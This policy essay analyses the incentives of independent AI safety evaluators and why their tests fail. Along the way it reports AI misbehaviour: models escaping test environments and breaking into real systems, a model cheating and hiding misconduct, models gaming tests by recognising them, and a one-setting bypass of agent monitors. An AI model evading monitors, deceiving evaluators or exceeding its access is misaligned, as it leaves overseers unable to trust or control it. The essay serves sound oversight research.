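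A large consulting firm differs from both. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. A firm of that size wouldn't go bankrupt if it lost one testing contract, and it has a valuable reputation to protect. But it may have, or want, much more business with the developer than the testing.

Suppose a consulting firm makes a profit of $0.4 million a year from testing a developer's models and another $2 million from advising the same developer. If reporting a failure creates a 50% chance of losing all of this business, B rises from 2 to 12, and the L needed to make the firm report a failure rises from 10 to 60.

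Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to bar independent verification organizations (IVOs) from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They also support a rule, from 2025 guidance by Stosz and colleagues, that would exclude anyone who owns shares in the evaluated company or has an immediate family member who does.

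The AI Evaluator Forum's ban on result-dependent pay has a similar purpose. Each of these rules removes a particular temptation. In the consulting example, a ban on advisory work would bring B back down from 12 to 2. None of the rules removes the remaining 2, which comes from the hope of another testing contract.

Some of B isn't financial. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that finds much social and cultural overlap between evaluators and developers' staff, who often share professional networks and have similar ideas about which risks matter. An evaluator may find it awkward to accuse friends of carelessness. It may also never think to test for a danger that nobody in its circle worries about, which lowers the detection rate without any dishonesty.

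### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. This was the first *embedded assessment* of a leading AI developer, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. An embedded evaluator gets much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually while working in the developer's offices.

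The METR employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. In one case, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. Some would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

METR and Redwood Research carried out a second assessment at OpenAI in July and August to investigate how OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The visit was planned for two days but grew to six after OpenAI agreed to let them return to clear up questions about early versions of their report. Even so, they couldn't question the model involved or directly access some of the relevant data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

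In September, after growing public and political pressure, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, promised to host embedded evaluators. Amodei went further by offering ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Embedding evaluators should raise the detection rate, but it is likely to raise B too, especially because a company that has made only a voluntary pledge can end the arrangement at any time.

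This problem is less severe in other industries that use resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and a banking regulator keeps inspectors permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These inspectors work for the government, so a plant or bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them.

Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the new arrangements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep editorial control over it. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and the evaluator would tell readers whether a deletion affected the conclusions. This seems a good way to raise q without revealing secrets, because an overseer who learned that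 a deletion affected the conclusions would know where to ask questions.

The same paper makes other suggestions that would affect B and q:

- *Timing.* If the developer decides when to invite an evaluator, it may do so only when it expects good news. Regular or unannounced visits would prevent this, though unannounced visits are hard to combine with security checks.
- *Jobs.* The paper suggests cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets. If these covered jobs at the developer itself, they would also stop it from rewarding a friendly evaluator with a job.
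- *Outside review.* Colleagues who don't work at the developer could review the embedded team's findings from time to time.

Sharing documents with an outsider can also make it easier for a court to demand them later. That would raise q, but it gives the developer a reason to share less.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The accord describes four layers of protection that a company should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone else (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

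The accord originally had no dates. After meeting with the administration in December, the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They have until January 31, 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

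Each company chooses its own auditor and will hire that auditor a month before the company has to decide what minimum standards its controls should meet. The auditor will assess those controls, so a clean report will be good news about the company's models only if the controls are the right ones.

The accord also has little effect on q or L. The report goes to the board, and Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly.

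Some auditors are unhappy with the accord too. In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI assessments, complains that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's safety controls could apparently also audit them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that careless auditors could undercut those who do the work properly.

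Both articles come from people who would benefit from stricter rules, but the worry about undercutting is reasonable. With the usual testing cost of 0.5, a firm that did a tenth of the work could charge 0.45 less and make the same profit. A company that only wanted to meet the deadline would have no reason to pay the difference.

The board committee could lower B by hiring the auditor itself and giving the managers no say. In US public companies, the board's audit committee already does this for the financial auditor. But directors also want the company to do well, so B wouldn't fall to zero.

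### What the state laws require

California's governor approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the same date. Accounts conflict on whether the bill passed that year, and part of the confusion may come from earlier drafts, which would have set up a new state commission. The final version gives an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, until January 1, 2028 to decide how an evaluator can qualify as an IVO.

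SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. It explicitly allows an IVO to take money from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. An IVO also can't depend on that company for its operations or management. The agency has to consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgment, so it could also limit how much of an IVO's income comes from one client.

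An IVO can lose its status for misrepresentation in an audit report, a serious conflict of interest or poor record-keeping. The record-keeping ground may be the most useful, because the agency could punish a skipped test even if the model was safe. But the law doesn't provide for routine back-checks. An IVO has to report its methods and funding to the state each year, but not its findings about particular models.

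The threat of losing IVO status may also be weak while hiring an IVO remains optional. If the status adds $0.5 million a year in profit, it is worth about $5 million, which is half the L of 10 needed to make an evaluator with a B of 2 report a failure.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. Auditors must register by 2029.

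Illinois is stricter with developers. From 2028, SB 315 requires the largest ones to hire a competent and "financially independent" auditor every year. A court might decide that this rules out any auditor that depends on a developer's fees, or only those with financial ties such as shares or loans.

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which among other things requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and get a clean report. Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that licenses the auditors, so an auditor could not lose a licence for filing a false report.

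Connecticut's pilot program, which became law in May 2026, lets the state select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. Companies take part voluntarily, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. In California, an audit under SB 813 is also relevant evidence in a lawsuit about harm, though it doesn't settle the case.

A clean report that helps in court is worth more to a developer, which could then offer an evaluator a bigger reward for hiding a failure. In the earlier example of a side deal, L had to be at least 60 to prevent the deal. If a clean report were worth another 3 in court, L would have to be at least 75. But the people suing would probably demand the evaluator's records. If that raised q from 0.2 to 0.3, an L of 50 would be enough, so the legal benefit could make evaluators more honest overall.

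Virginia has only commissioned a study of independent verification organisations (IVOs), and Ohio is considering a voluntary licence for them. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test their models.

### The proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would make the very largest developers undergo an assessment every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs that carry out the assessments.

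| | Status | Must developers hire an evaluator? | Who decides which evaluators qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | They promised to by the end of 2026 | Each developer |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot program | No | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year | No named authority |
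| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill | Yes, every six months | Department of Commerce |

A federal licence would be worth more than California's optional status because developers would have to hire somebody who held one, but the threat of losing it might still not be enough to make an IVO run the test. If, as before, each client is worth $4 million to an IVO and reporting a failure creates a 50% chance of losing one, B is $2 million. If losing the licence is the only penalty and q is 0.2, an IVO with three clients has $12 million at stake, enough to make it report a failure it has found. Running the test becomes worthwhile only when $30.8 million is at stake, which would take eight clients. If the law covered only four developers, an IVO that worked for all of them would have $16 million to lose, so the Department of Commerce would have to check its work closely enough to raise q to about 0.39.

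A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also proposed assessments twice a year. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because an evaluator that tested properly and missed a danger shouldn't face ruin. In the worked example, excusing honest misses cuts the L needed for real testing from 30.8 to 18.5. But the draft would also protect a careless evaluator, and it might be hard to prove that a rushed test was wilful misconduct.

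Evaluators' reports also matter less if the government rarely acts on them. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. If an evaluator found a less extreme problem, the developer's loss P would come mostly from bad publicity, which may not deter it from cutting its safety work.

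Kalkar and colleagues compare eight US laws and bills and don't mention pooled fees or assigned evaluators in any of them. So developers will presumably continue to choose and pay their evaluators under most of these laws.

### A common fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers should no longer choose their evaluators or pay them directly. A law would require developers to pay into a fund, with larger fees for more complicated assessments. An independently governed administrator would choose an evaluator for each assessment and pay it from the fund, and a separate body would decide which evaluators qualify.

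US regulators already collect money in similar ways. Public companies pay fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid since 1992 for the government to review their products. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust. If AI developers financed their evaluators like this, an evaluator would not have to please a particular client, but evaluators as a group would still have to keep developers willing to pay.

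The proposal would also raise q in several ways. Before testing, the evaluator would record its plan, including the exact version of the system and the evidence it needs. The fund would set aside money for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. The oversight body would inspect some assessments chosen at random, some that were especially important, and some that had drawn credible complaints. Evaluators might also have to take proficiency tests disguised as ordinary work, similar to the planted errors that keep blockchain verifiers alert.

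Together, these changes would greatly reduce how much an evaluator must stand to lose for it to have reason to be honest. If it had no client to please and skipped tests came to light 20% of the time, the risk of losing $2.5 million would be enough to make it do the work. A place on the approved list that brought in a profit of $0.25 million a year would be worth that much. An evaluator with ten assessments under way could save $5 million by skipping the tests in all of them, so its place would have to be worth about $5.6 million.

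Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, and giving the public a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. They also want evaluators to be able to conclude that they had insufficient evidence, which would stop a developer from getting a clean report by withholding whatever might count against it.

The main difficulty is that hardly any of the necessary institutions exist. AI evaluators have no agreed qualifications, and few proven methods for some of the questions they would have to answer. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool can work, but the regulator there already knew how to measure the smoke that the auditors were checking.

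### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Under Weil's alternative, compulsory liability insurance, insurers would choose the evaluators. Insurers lose money when a test misses something, so they would want to hear about failures before selling a policy, and evaluators would no longer lose business by reporting them. But insurers might not order enough tests.

With the usual numbers, a test finds a breach 12% of the time. The insurer can then refuse to cover the model until the developer fixes it, and so avoid the claims that it would have expected to pay. A test that costs 0.5 is therefore worthwhile only if the expected claims on an unsafe model are above

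0.5 / 0.12 = 4.17

If the policy pays out at most $100 million, an unsafe model would need at least a 4.2% chance of causing a claim for the full amount.

Rare disasters are the hardest case. Suppose an unsafe model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The public's expected loss is $10 million, and the test would be worth $1.2 million to the public, more than twice its cost. But the policy limit reduces the insurer's expected loss to $0.1 million, so the insurer would skip the test. The insurer would pay for the test only if the limit were at least about $4.2 billion.

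A government could require a test as a condition of insurance, but the insurer would then buy some tests only because it had to. It might look for the cheapest evaluator, as a developer would.

### Government evaluators

The government could also do the testing itself. OpenAI already works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the federal government spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced models for national security risks (Newsday, 2026).

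A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's fees, but companies take part in the US program voluntarily, so the government needs their cooperation to see the next model. A law requiring access would remove this part of B.

The government may also want the developers to succeed. Trump postponed signing a similar policy less than two weeks before the June order because he was concerned it could weaken America's technological lead. An official who finds a serious problem in a leading American model may be giving unwelcome news to the people who control their budget. Kalkar and colleagues mention political shifts, funding restrictions and limits on government salaries as reasons to consider placing the body that oversees IVOs outside government. The same pressures would affect government testers.

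Secrecy makes these pressures harder to detect. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that the rules for the federal reviews were confidential and asked Trump to publish them. Some test results have to stay secret, but there is less reason to hide the procedure. If people outside the government don't know what a review includes, they can't tell a thorough one from a formality, and q is likely to be low.

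An independent agency with a protected budget and a legal right of access would avoid many of these problems. It could also concentrate on back-checks, which would take far fewer staff than testing every model.

### Why developers might keep some choice

There are sensible reasons to let developers choose their evaluators, most obviously speed. Anthropic and METR could arrange an assessment without waiting for anyone else, whereas California's agency has until 2028 just to publish its criteria. New testing methods may also be easier to try when both sides have agreed to the experiment and can abandon it if it fails.

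Assigning evaluators to developers could also limit their access. An evaluator may see training methods that competitors would love to copy, so a developer will share more with people it trusts. A law can require access, but requiring helpfulness is harder, and a hostile developer could make an assigned evaluator's job miserable by answering every request slowly and literally.

Developers may also be good judges of expertise because they know which outside teams have found real problems in the past. A distant administrator might choose a competent evaluator from the wrong field, such as someone with no training in virology to test a model's knowledge of it. But developers can also use what they know about past evaluations to avoid the team most likely to find a problem.

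Limiting the developer's choice, rather than leaving it free, may keep some of these advantages. Suppose three teams are qualified for a job, two strict and one lenient. A developer that wants an easy test will always pick the lenient team if it can choose freely. If an administrator instead let the developer reject one team and then drew one of the other two at random, the developer would reject a strict team and get the lenient one half the time, compared with a third of the time if it couldn't reject any. A developer with a real security concern could still use its rejection, or ask for another if it could convince the administrator that the danger was genuine.

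## When nobody knows how well the test detects danger

Changing who picks and pays the evaluator can't improve a weak test. In nearly every worked example so far, the full test has a detection rate of 0.6, and the overseer, the evaluator and the developer all know that figure. For most AI risks, nobody has measured the rate, and the evaluator often chooses the method that determines it.

### One record, two explanations

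Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe and the true detection rate is 0.2. An honest evaluator exposes 40 of the unsafe models and misses 160. It gives 960 models clean reports, and 16.7% of them are unsafe, compared with 9.1% if the rate were 0.6. The overseer put the risk at 20% before the test, so a clean report should lower that estimate only slightly.

The weaker test also produces a better-looking record, with 96% of reports clean instead of 88%. Collecting more reports doesn't help, because the overseer can learn only πd, the share of models that fail, from the record. The overseer would see an 88% clean rate if 20% of models were unsafe and the test caught 60% of them, but also if 60% were unsafe and the test caught 20% of them. In the second case, 55% of the models with clean reports would be unsafe.

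METR (2026) faced a version of this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on tasks quite openly, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably also catch something worse. METR says it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Fewer recorded failures can mean that either π or d has fallen.

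Uncertainty about d also makes repeated tests less reassuring. Suppose the overseer thinks rates of 0.2 and 0.6 are equally likely. After one clean report, the chance that the model is unsafe is 13%, the same as if the rate were known to be 0.4. After ten clean runs of the same test, it is 1.3%, almost nine times what a known rate of 0.4 would give. Most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the test was the weak one all along. (This assumes that each run is an independent chance to find the breach, which is generous.)

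A developer can learn the test's detection rate, d, faster than the overseer can. If the developer knows that it cut its safety work and its model passes anyway, it should raise its probability that the test is the weak one from 50% to 67%. The overseer doesn't know whether the model was unsafe, so it can raise its probability only to 52%. Once the developer is confident that d is 0.2, a penalty of 10 won't deter it from cutting safety work, even if the overseer tests every model.

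*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a similar kind of learning, in which a firm doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to carry out audits and finds out by watching how often they happen. Suppose a working inspector audits the firm in half of all years and an impaired one in a tenth of them. If the firm initially thinks the two are equally likely, then after three years without an audit it should put the chance that its inspector is impaired at 85%.

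### What sets the detection rate

A test's detection rate depends heavily on the harness used to run the model. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler harness. For instance, GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness preserved the important parts of a long session.

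Results also depend on the budget, which evaluators usually measure in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. When the UK's AI Security Institute compared seven models on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If a score is still rising as the budget grows, OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe it as a lower bound.

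AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget could change a verdict. It measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. The best recent models could reliably complete tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a safety standard set the limit at ten hours, an honest evaluator with the smaller budget would report no breach, while one with the larger budget would report a breach. The larger budget would raise the detection rate for that breach from roughly zero to nearly one.

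The same test can also get worse at detecting danger over time. In tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, newer models kept improving at high token budgets, while older ones gained much less. So an evaluator that never changes its budget will probably miss more of what each new generation can do. This isn't true of every subject. On a set of health questions, extra tokens soon stopped helping.

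How a test is scored can matter as much as the budget. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the model's cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

Access also makes a difference. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the problem, one of them after a single researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing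 strong conclusions from four teams, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%.

A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring d. The researchers trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden flaws, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the flaw. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The most helpful extra tool had another AI write varied texts for the model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. A tool meant to make the models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, apparently because the models began confessing to faults they didn't have.

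The results also varied with how the models had been trained. Averaged across the tools, the investigator found 51.3% of flaws in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 flaws. The illustrative rates of 0.6 and 0.2 are therefore close to the range Sheshadri and colleagues observed. But their figures can't be taken as the detection rate for a real evaluation. The investigator knew there was something to find, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. However, the investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might have done better.

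An overseer could use the same approach to measure the tests it relies on. If a test exposes at least five of ten planted breaches, its detection rate is unlikely to be as low as 0.2, because a test with that rate would expose that many only 3% of the time. This estimate would apply only to breaches like the planted ones, and people often worry most about breaches that nobody knows how to plant.

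### Letting the evaluator choose the test

In the basic model of a paid evaluator, the evaluator's only choice before reporting was whether to run the full test, which costs 0.5 and has a detection rate of 0.6. Now suppose there is also a cheap test, which costs 0.1 and has a detection rate of 0.2. Perhaps it uses a small budget and a standard set of questions.

If the overseer penalises every false clean report that comes to light, the full test has one advantage for the evaluator. It catches an extra 8% of all models (0.2 × 0.4), and so avoids 8% × qL in expected penalties. But it costs 0.4 more to run, and each additional failure it finds costs the evaluator B = 2 in lost business. The evaluator therefore prefers the full test if

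0.08 × (qL − 2) ≥ 0.4, or qL ≥ 7

With q at 0.2, L must be at least 35. The table shows what each choice costs the evaluator on average, including testing, lost business and expected penalties:

| Evaluator's choice | All misses penalised, L = 20 | All misses penalised, L = 30 | All misses penalised, L = 40 | Only lies penalised, L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the test, report clean | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
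| Cheap test, honest report | 0.82 | 1.14 | 1.46 | 0.18 |
| Full test, honest report | 1.06 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 0.74 |

An evaluator that stands to lose an amount L between 22.5 and 35 runs the cheap test. If there were no cheap test, it would run the full test as long as L was at least 30.8. So when L is 32, for example, the evaluator runs the cheap test instead of the full one, which makes its clean reports less informative.

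The last column is more worrying. It assumes that the overseer penalises an evaluator only for lying, either by claiming to have run a test it skipped or by hiding a failure it found. The cheap test then always costs the evaluator 0.56 less than the full one. Raising the penalty L from $40 million to $40 billion doesn't change this difference, because an evaluator that runs either test and reports the result honestly never pays the penalty. The evaluator therefore picks the weakest method the rules allow and reports the result truthfully.

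This undermines the case for excusing honest misses. That policy lowered the L needed for real testing, but only because the evaluator had only one test available. If the evaluator can choose its test, the policy removes the main reason to choose a good one. Even an evaluator with no interest in pleasing the developer would save 0.4 by using the cheap test.

### Who should bear the cost of an honest miss

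The obvious response, penalising every miss, is hard on careful evaluators. With L at 35, an evaluator that always ran the full test and told the truth would still lose $35 million on about one job in 62. Averaged over all its jobs, that is more than the test costs. Few small organisations could survive even one such loss.

It is also unfair because a miss can depend on things the evaluator doesn't control. In the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, the same investigator with the same tools missed 49% of flaws in the easiest group of models and 78% in the hardest. With an L of 35 and the other usual numbers, an evaluator with those miss rates would expect to lose about $0.7 million per job on the easy models and $1.1 million on the hard ones. Evaluators would charge more for the hard models, which most need a good test, or refuse to test them.

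Still, penalising misses gives evaluators a reason to invent better tests, and they know more about testing methods than a regulator does. An evaluator that only has to follow an approved procedure lacks that incentive and may keep using the procedure long after realising that it no longer works.

A reasonable compromise would be to specify the method and pay for it. In the example, an extra 0.56 for every documented full test would make the evaluator willing to run it, even with no liability for misses. The extra testing costs 0.4, and the other 0.16 makes up for the business the evaluator is likely to lose by testing better. The overseer would still need to check the records, decide what counts as a full test, and keep revising that definition. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's results have stopped improving with more tokens, which would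 at least rule out the most obvious kind of cheap test.

Liability for missed dangers makes more sense for a large evaluator or an insurer, which could spread the losses over many jobs. A small nonprofit held liable would probably do fewer evaluations.

### Back-checks with the same blind spots

The discovery rate q has also been fixed so far, but if it comes from back-checks, it depends on how well they detect danger. Suppose the overseer back-checks a random 20% of clean reports with a full test that misses dangers independently of the first test. This exposes 60% of the false clean reports that are checked, so q is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. L would then have to be 58 instead of 35 to make the evaluator choose the full test. If the overseer used the cheap test for back-checks, q would be 0.04 and L would have to be 175.

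Two tests may also miss the same things for the same reason. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model of this from reliability engineering. They apply it to an AI system and the AI that audits it, but it works equally well for two tests. Let γ be the probability that a shared blind spot hides a breach from both tests, and let r be the probability that a test misses a breach for reasons of its own. Then

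chance that both tests miss a breach = γ + (1 − γ)r²

If γ is 0.2 and r is 0.25, each test alone still misses 40% of breaches. But 25% of breaches get past both tests, compared with 16% if the tests were independent. The back-check therefore exposes only 37.5% of the first evaluator's honest misses, and q for those misses falls from 0.12 to 0.075.

In this example, adding more tests of the same kind can't bring the share of missed breaches below γ, which is 20%. A single second test with entirely different weaknesses would bring it down to 16%.

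People who work separately still often make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. The problem could be worse with AI auditors, because two of them may use the same underlying model.

Different AI models can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Their mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, but nine equally accurate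 independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

These were language puzzles, so the overlap could be larger or smaller in safety testing. But an overseer that treated a result as nearly certain because several AI auditors agreed on it would probably be making the same mistake.

A back-check is better at detecting low effort when it shares the full test's blind spots. Suppose it finds exactly the same breaches as the full test, and the cheap test finds only some of them. The back-check then never contradicts an evaluator that ran the full test, but often contradicts one that ran the cheap test. An L of 35 is enough to make the evaluator choose the full test, compared with 58 when the back-check is independent. But such a back-check cannot reveal dangers that the full test misses, so the overseer should repeat the original method in some back-checks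 and use a very different one in others.

### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. If a model does this strategically, how often a test detects danger depends on the model's choices as well as the evaluator's method. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use game theory to work out what a test can show in that case, in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. They assume only that the model acts as if it were pursuing a goal, not that it has desires or consciousness.

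In their example, a company has built a coding assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write insecure code once released. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times.

If a misaligned assistant simply wrote insecure code 1% of the time, it would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests. If an assistant passed them all, the chance that it is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

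Suppose the assistant is strategic but can't tell a test from real use. It will fail if it misbehaves often, but it gains nothing from release if it never misbehaves. Its best strategy is to misbehave on each task with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. This gives it a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it writes insecure code about ten times after release. After 1,000 passes, the company should still put the chance of misalignment at about 27%.

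Running 10,000 tests wouldn't improve the odds of catching a strategic assistant, because it would misbehave on only about 1 task in 10,000 and still pass 37% of the time. But the extra tests would make it more cautious, so if it passed, it would write insecure code about once after release instead of ten times.

This example also assumes that a misaligned assistant gains nothing from being released and behaving well. If good behaviour after release were worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as misbehaviour, then by Kovařík and colleagues' formula, 1,000 tests would be enough to make it behave perfectly for as long as it couldn't tell when the tests were over.

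That safety is fragile. Suppose 5% of real tasks contain something that could never appear in a test, such as a confidential document that the assistant can verify is genuine. A misaligned assistant can behave perfectly until it sees such a clue, so it can pass any number of tests and still write insecure code in about 500 of the 10,000 real uses. Clues that give away a test are less dangerous if real use contains few clues of its own. The assistant may then take the absence of a clue as a sign that the task is real, and misbehave in a test without clues.

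A strategic model can also choose harm that the evaluator wouldn't recognise as harm, or that looks like an honest mistake. More tests don't help either, unless the people reading the results get better at spotting such harm.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking such simple models too literally, but they do suggest that an evaluator may gain more from making its tests resemble real use than from running more of them. Reading the AI's written reasoning can also help. OpenAI describes an Apollo Research test in which GPT-5.5 had a reason to do badly on purpose but still answered correctly. In 52% of those cases, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, which makes the good score less reassuring.

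### When the test does the damage

More realistic tests can be more dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had reached real systems on the internet during hacking tests run by two outside evaluators.

AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off safeguards to see what the models could do. The models were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but AISI found 19 events in which they went beyond that. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved one or more models from another company. In one event, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour. It thinks the lack of explicit instructions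 about using the internet may have contributed.

In Irregular's case, the test was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but someone had configured it wrongly. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one.

Neither case seems to have caused serious damage, but the risk adds to the cost of a realistic test. Suppose the full test has a 1% chance of causing $20 million of damage to outsiders, and the evaluator has to pay for that damage. The full test then costs 0.7 instead of 0.5. If the cheap test carries no such risk because it is completely isolated, the L needed for the evaluator to choose the full test rises from 35 to 47.5. If the evaluator doesn't have to pay for damage, it has too little reason to prevent it.

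The overseer has good reason to help pay for secure testing facilities. Without that help, the cheapest way for an evaluator to reduce its risk would be to make its tests less realistic, which would also make them worse at finding danger.

### AI auditors that change their minds

Evaluators increasingly use AI to do some of the checking. An AI auditor doesn't need to win the next contract, but the system it is auditing may be able to persuade it to give a clean report.

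*Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment with 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and the information that companies publish about their models. In each case, one AI made a decision that the evidence didn't quite support. An AI auditor gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the first AI could then reply, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

In 12% of cases, the auditor objected at first, then approved the decision without receiving any new evidence. It often turned its own objection into a caveat. In one example, the auditor noticed that a model did poorly for a group of small-business customers, but accepted the other AI's argument that disclosure and follow-up tests would be enough.

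A reminder to stay independent and not to treat confidence or polish as evidence cut these unsupported approvals to 4%. When the first AI couldn't reply, there were no unsupported approvals in 25 cases. The sample is small, but if the true rate were 12%, the chance of seeing none in 25 cases would be only about 4%.

If these rates applied to the usual full test, the effect would be modest. An auditor that found 60% of breaches but was then persuaded to dismiss 12% of those would in effect detect 53%. The share of unsafe models among those with clean reports would rise from 9.1% to 10.6%. But a developer that discovered a persuasive argument could reuse it, particularly if many evaluators relied on the same AI model.

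Developers sometimes have good answers, so banning replies would be a poor solution. The experiment's write-up includes a more precise suggestion. If an auditor objects that a requirement hasn't been met, it can approve the decision only after receiving evidence that it has, or explaining why the requirement no longer matters. This may be too strict, according to the write-up, since a new analysis of old facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. For AI safety tests, the overseer could at least ask to see both verdicts and everything the developer said in between.

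### Planning for a range of detection rates

Some of the earlier results don't depend on d at all. An evaluator that has already found a breach will report it if qL is at least B, however good or bad the test was. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer lowers B whatever the detection rate is. (If q comes from back-checks, their detection rate still matters.)

Where a result does depend on d, the overseer can often use a range instead of a single figure. If π is 20% and d is between 0.2 and 0.6, then between 9.1% and 16.7% of models with honest clean reports are unsafe. If the evaluator might be dishonest, the upper limit rises to 20%. An overseer deciding whether to allow a dangerous use of a model should probably use the upper end of the range.

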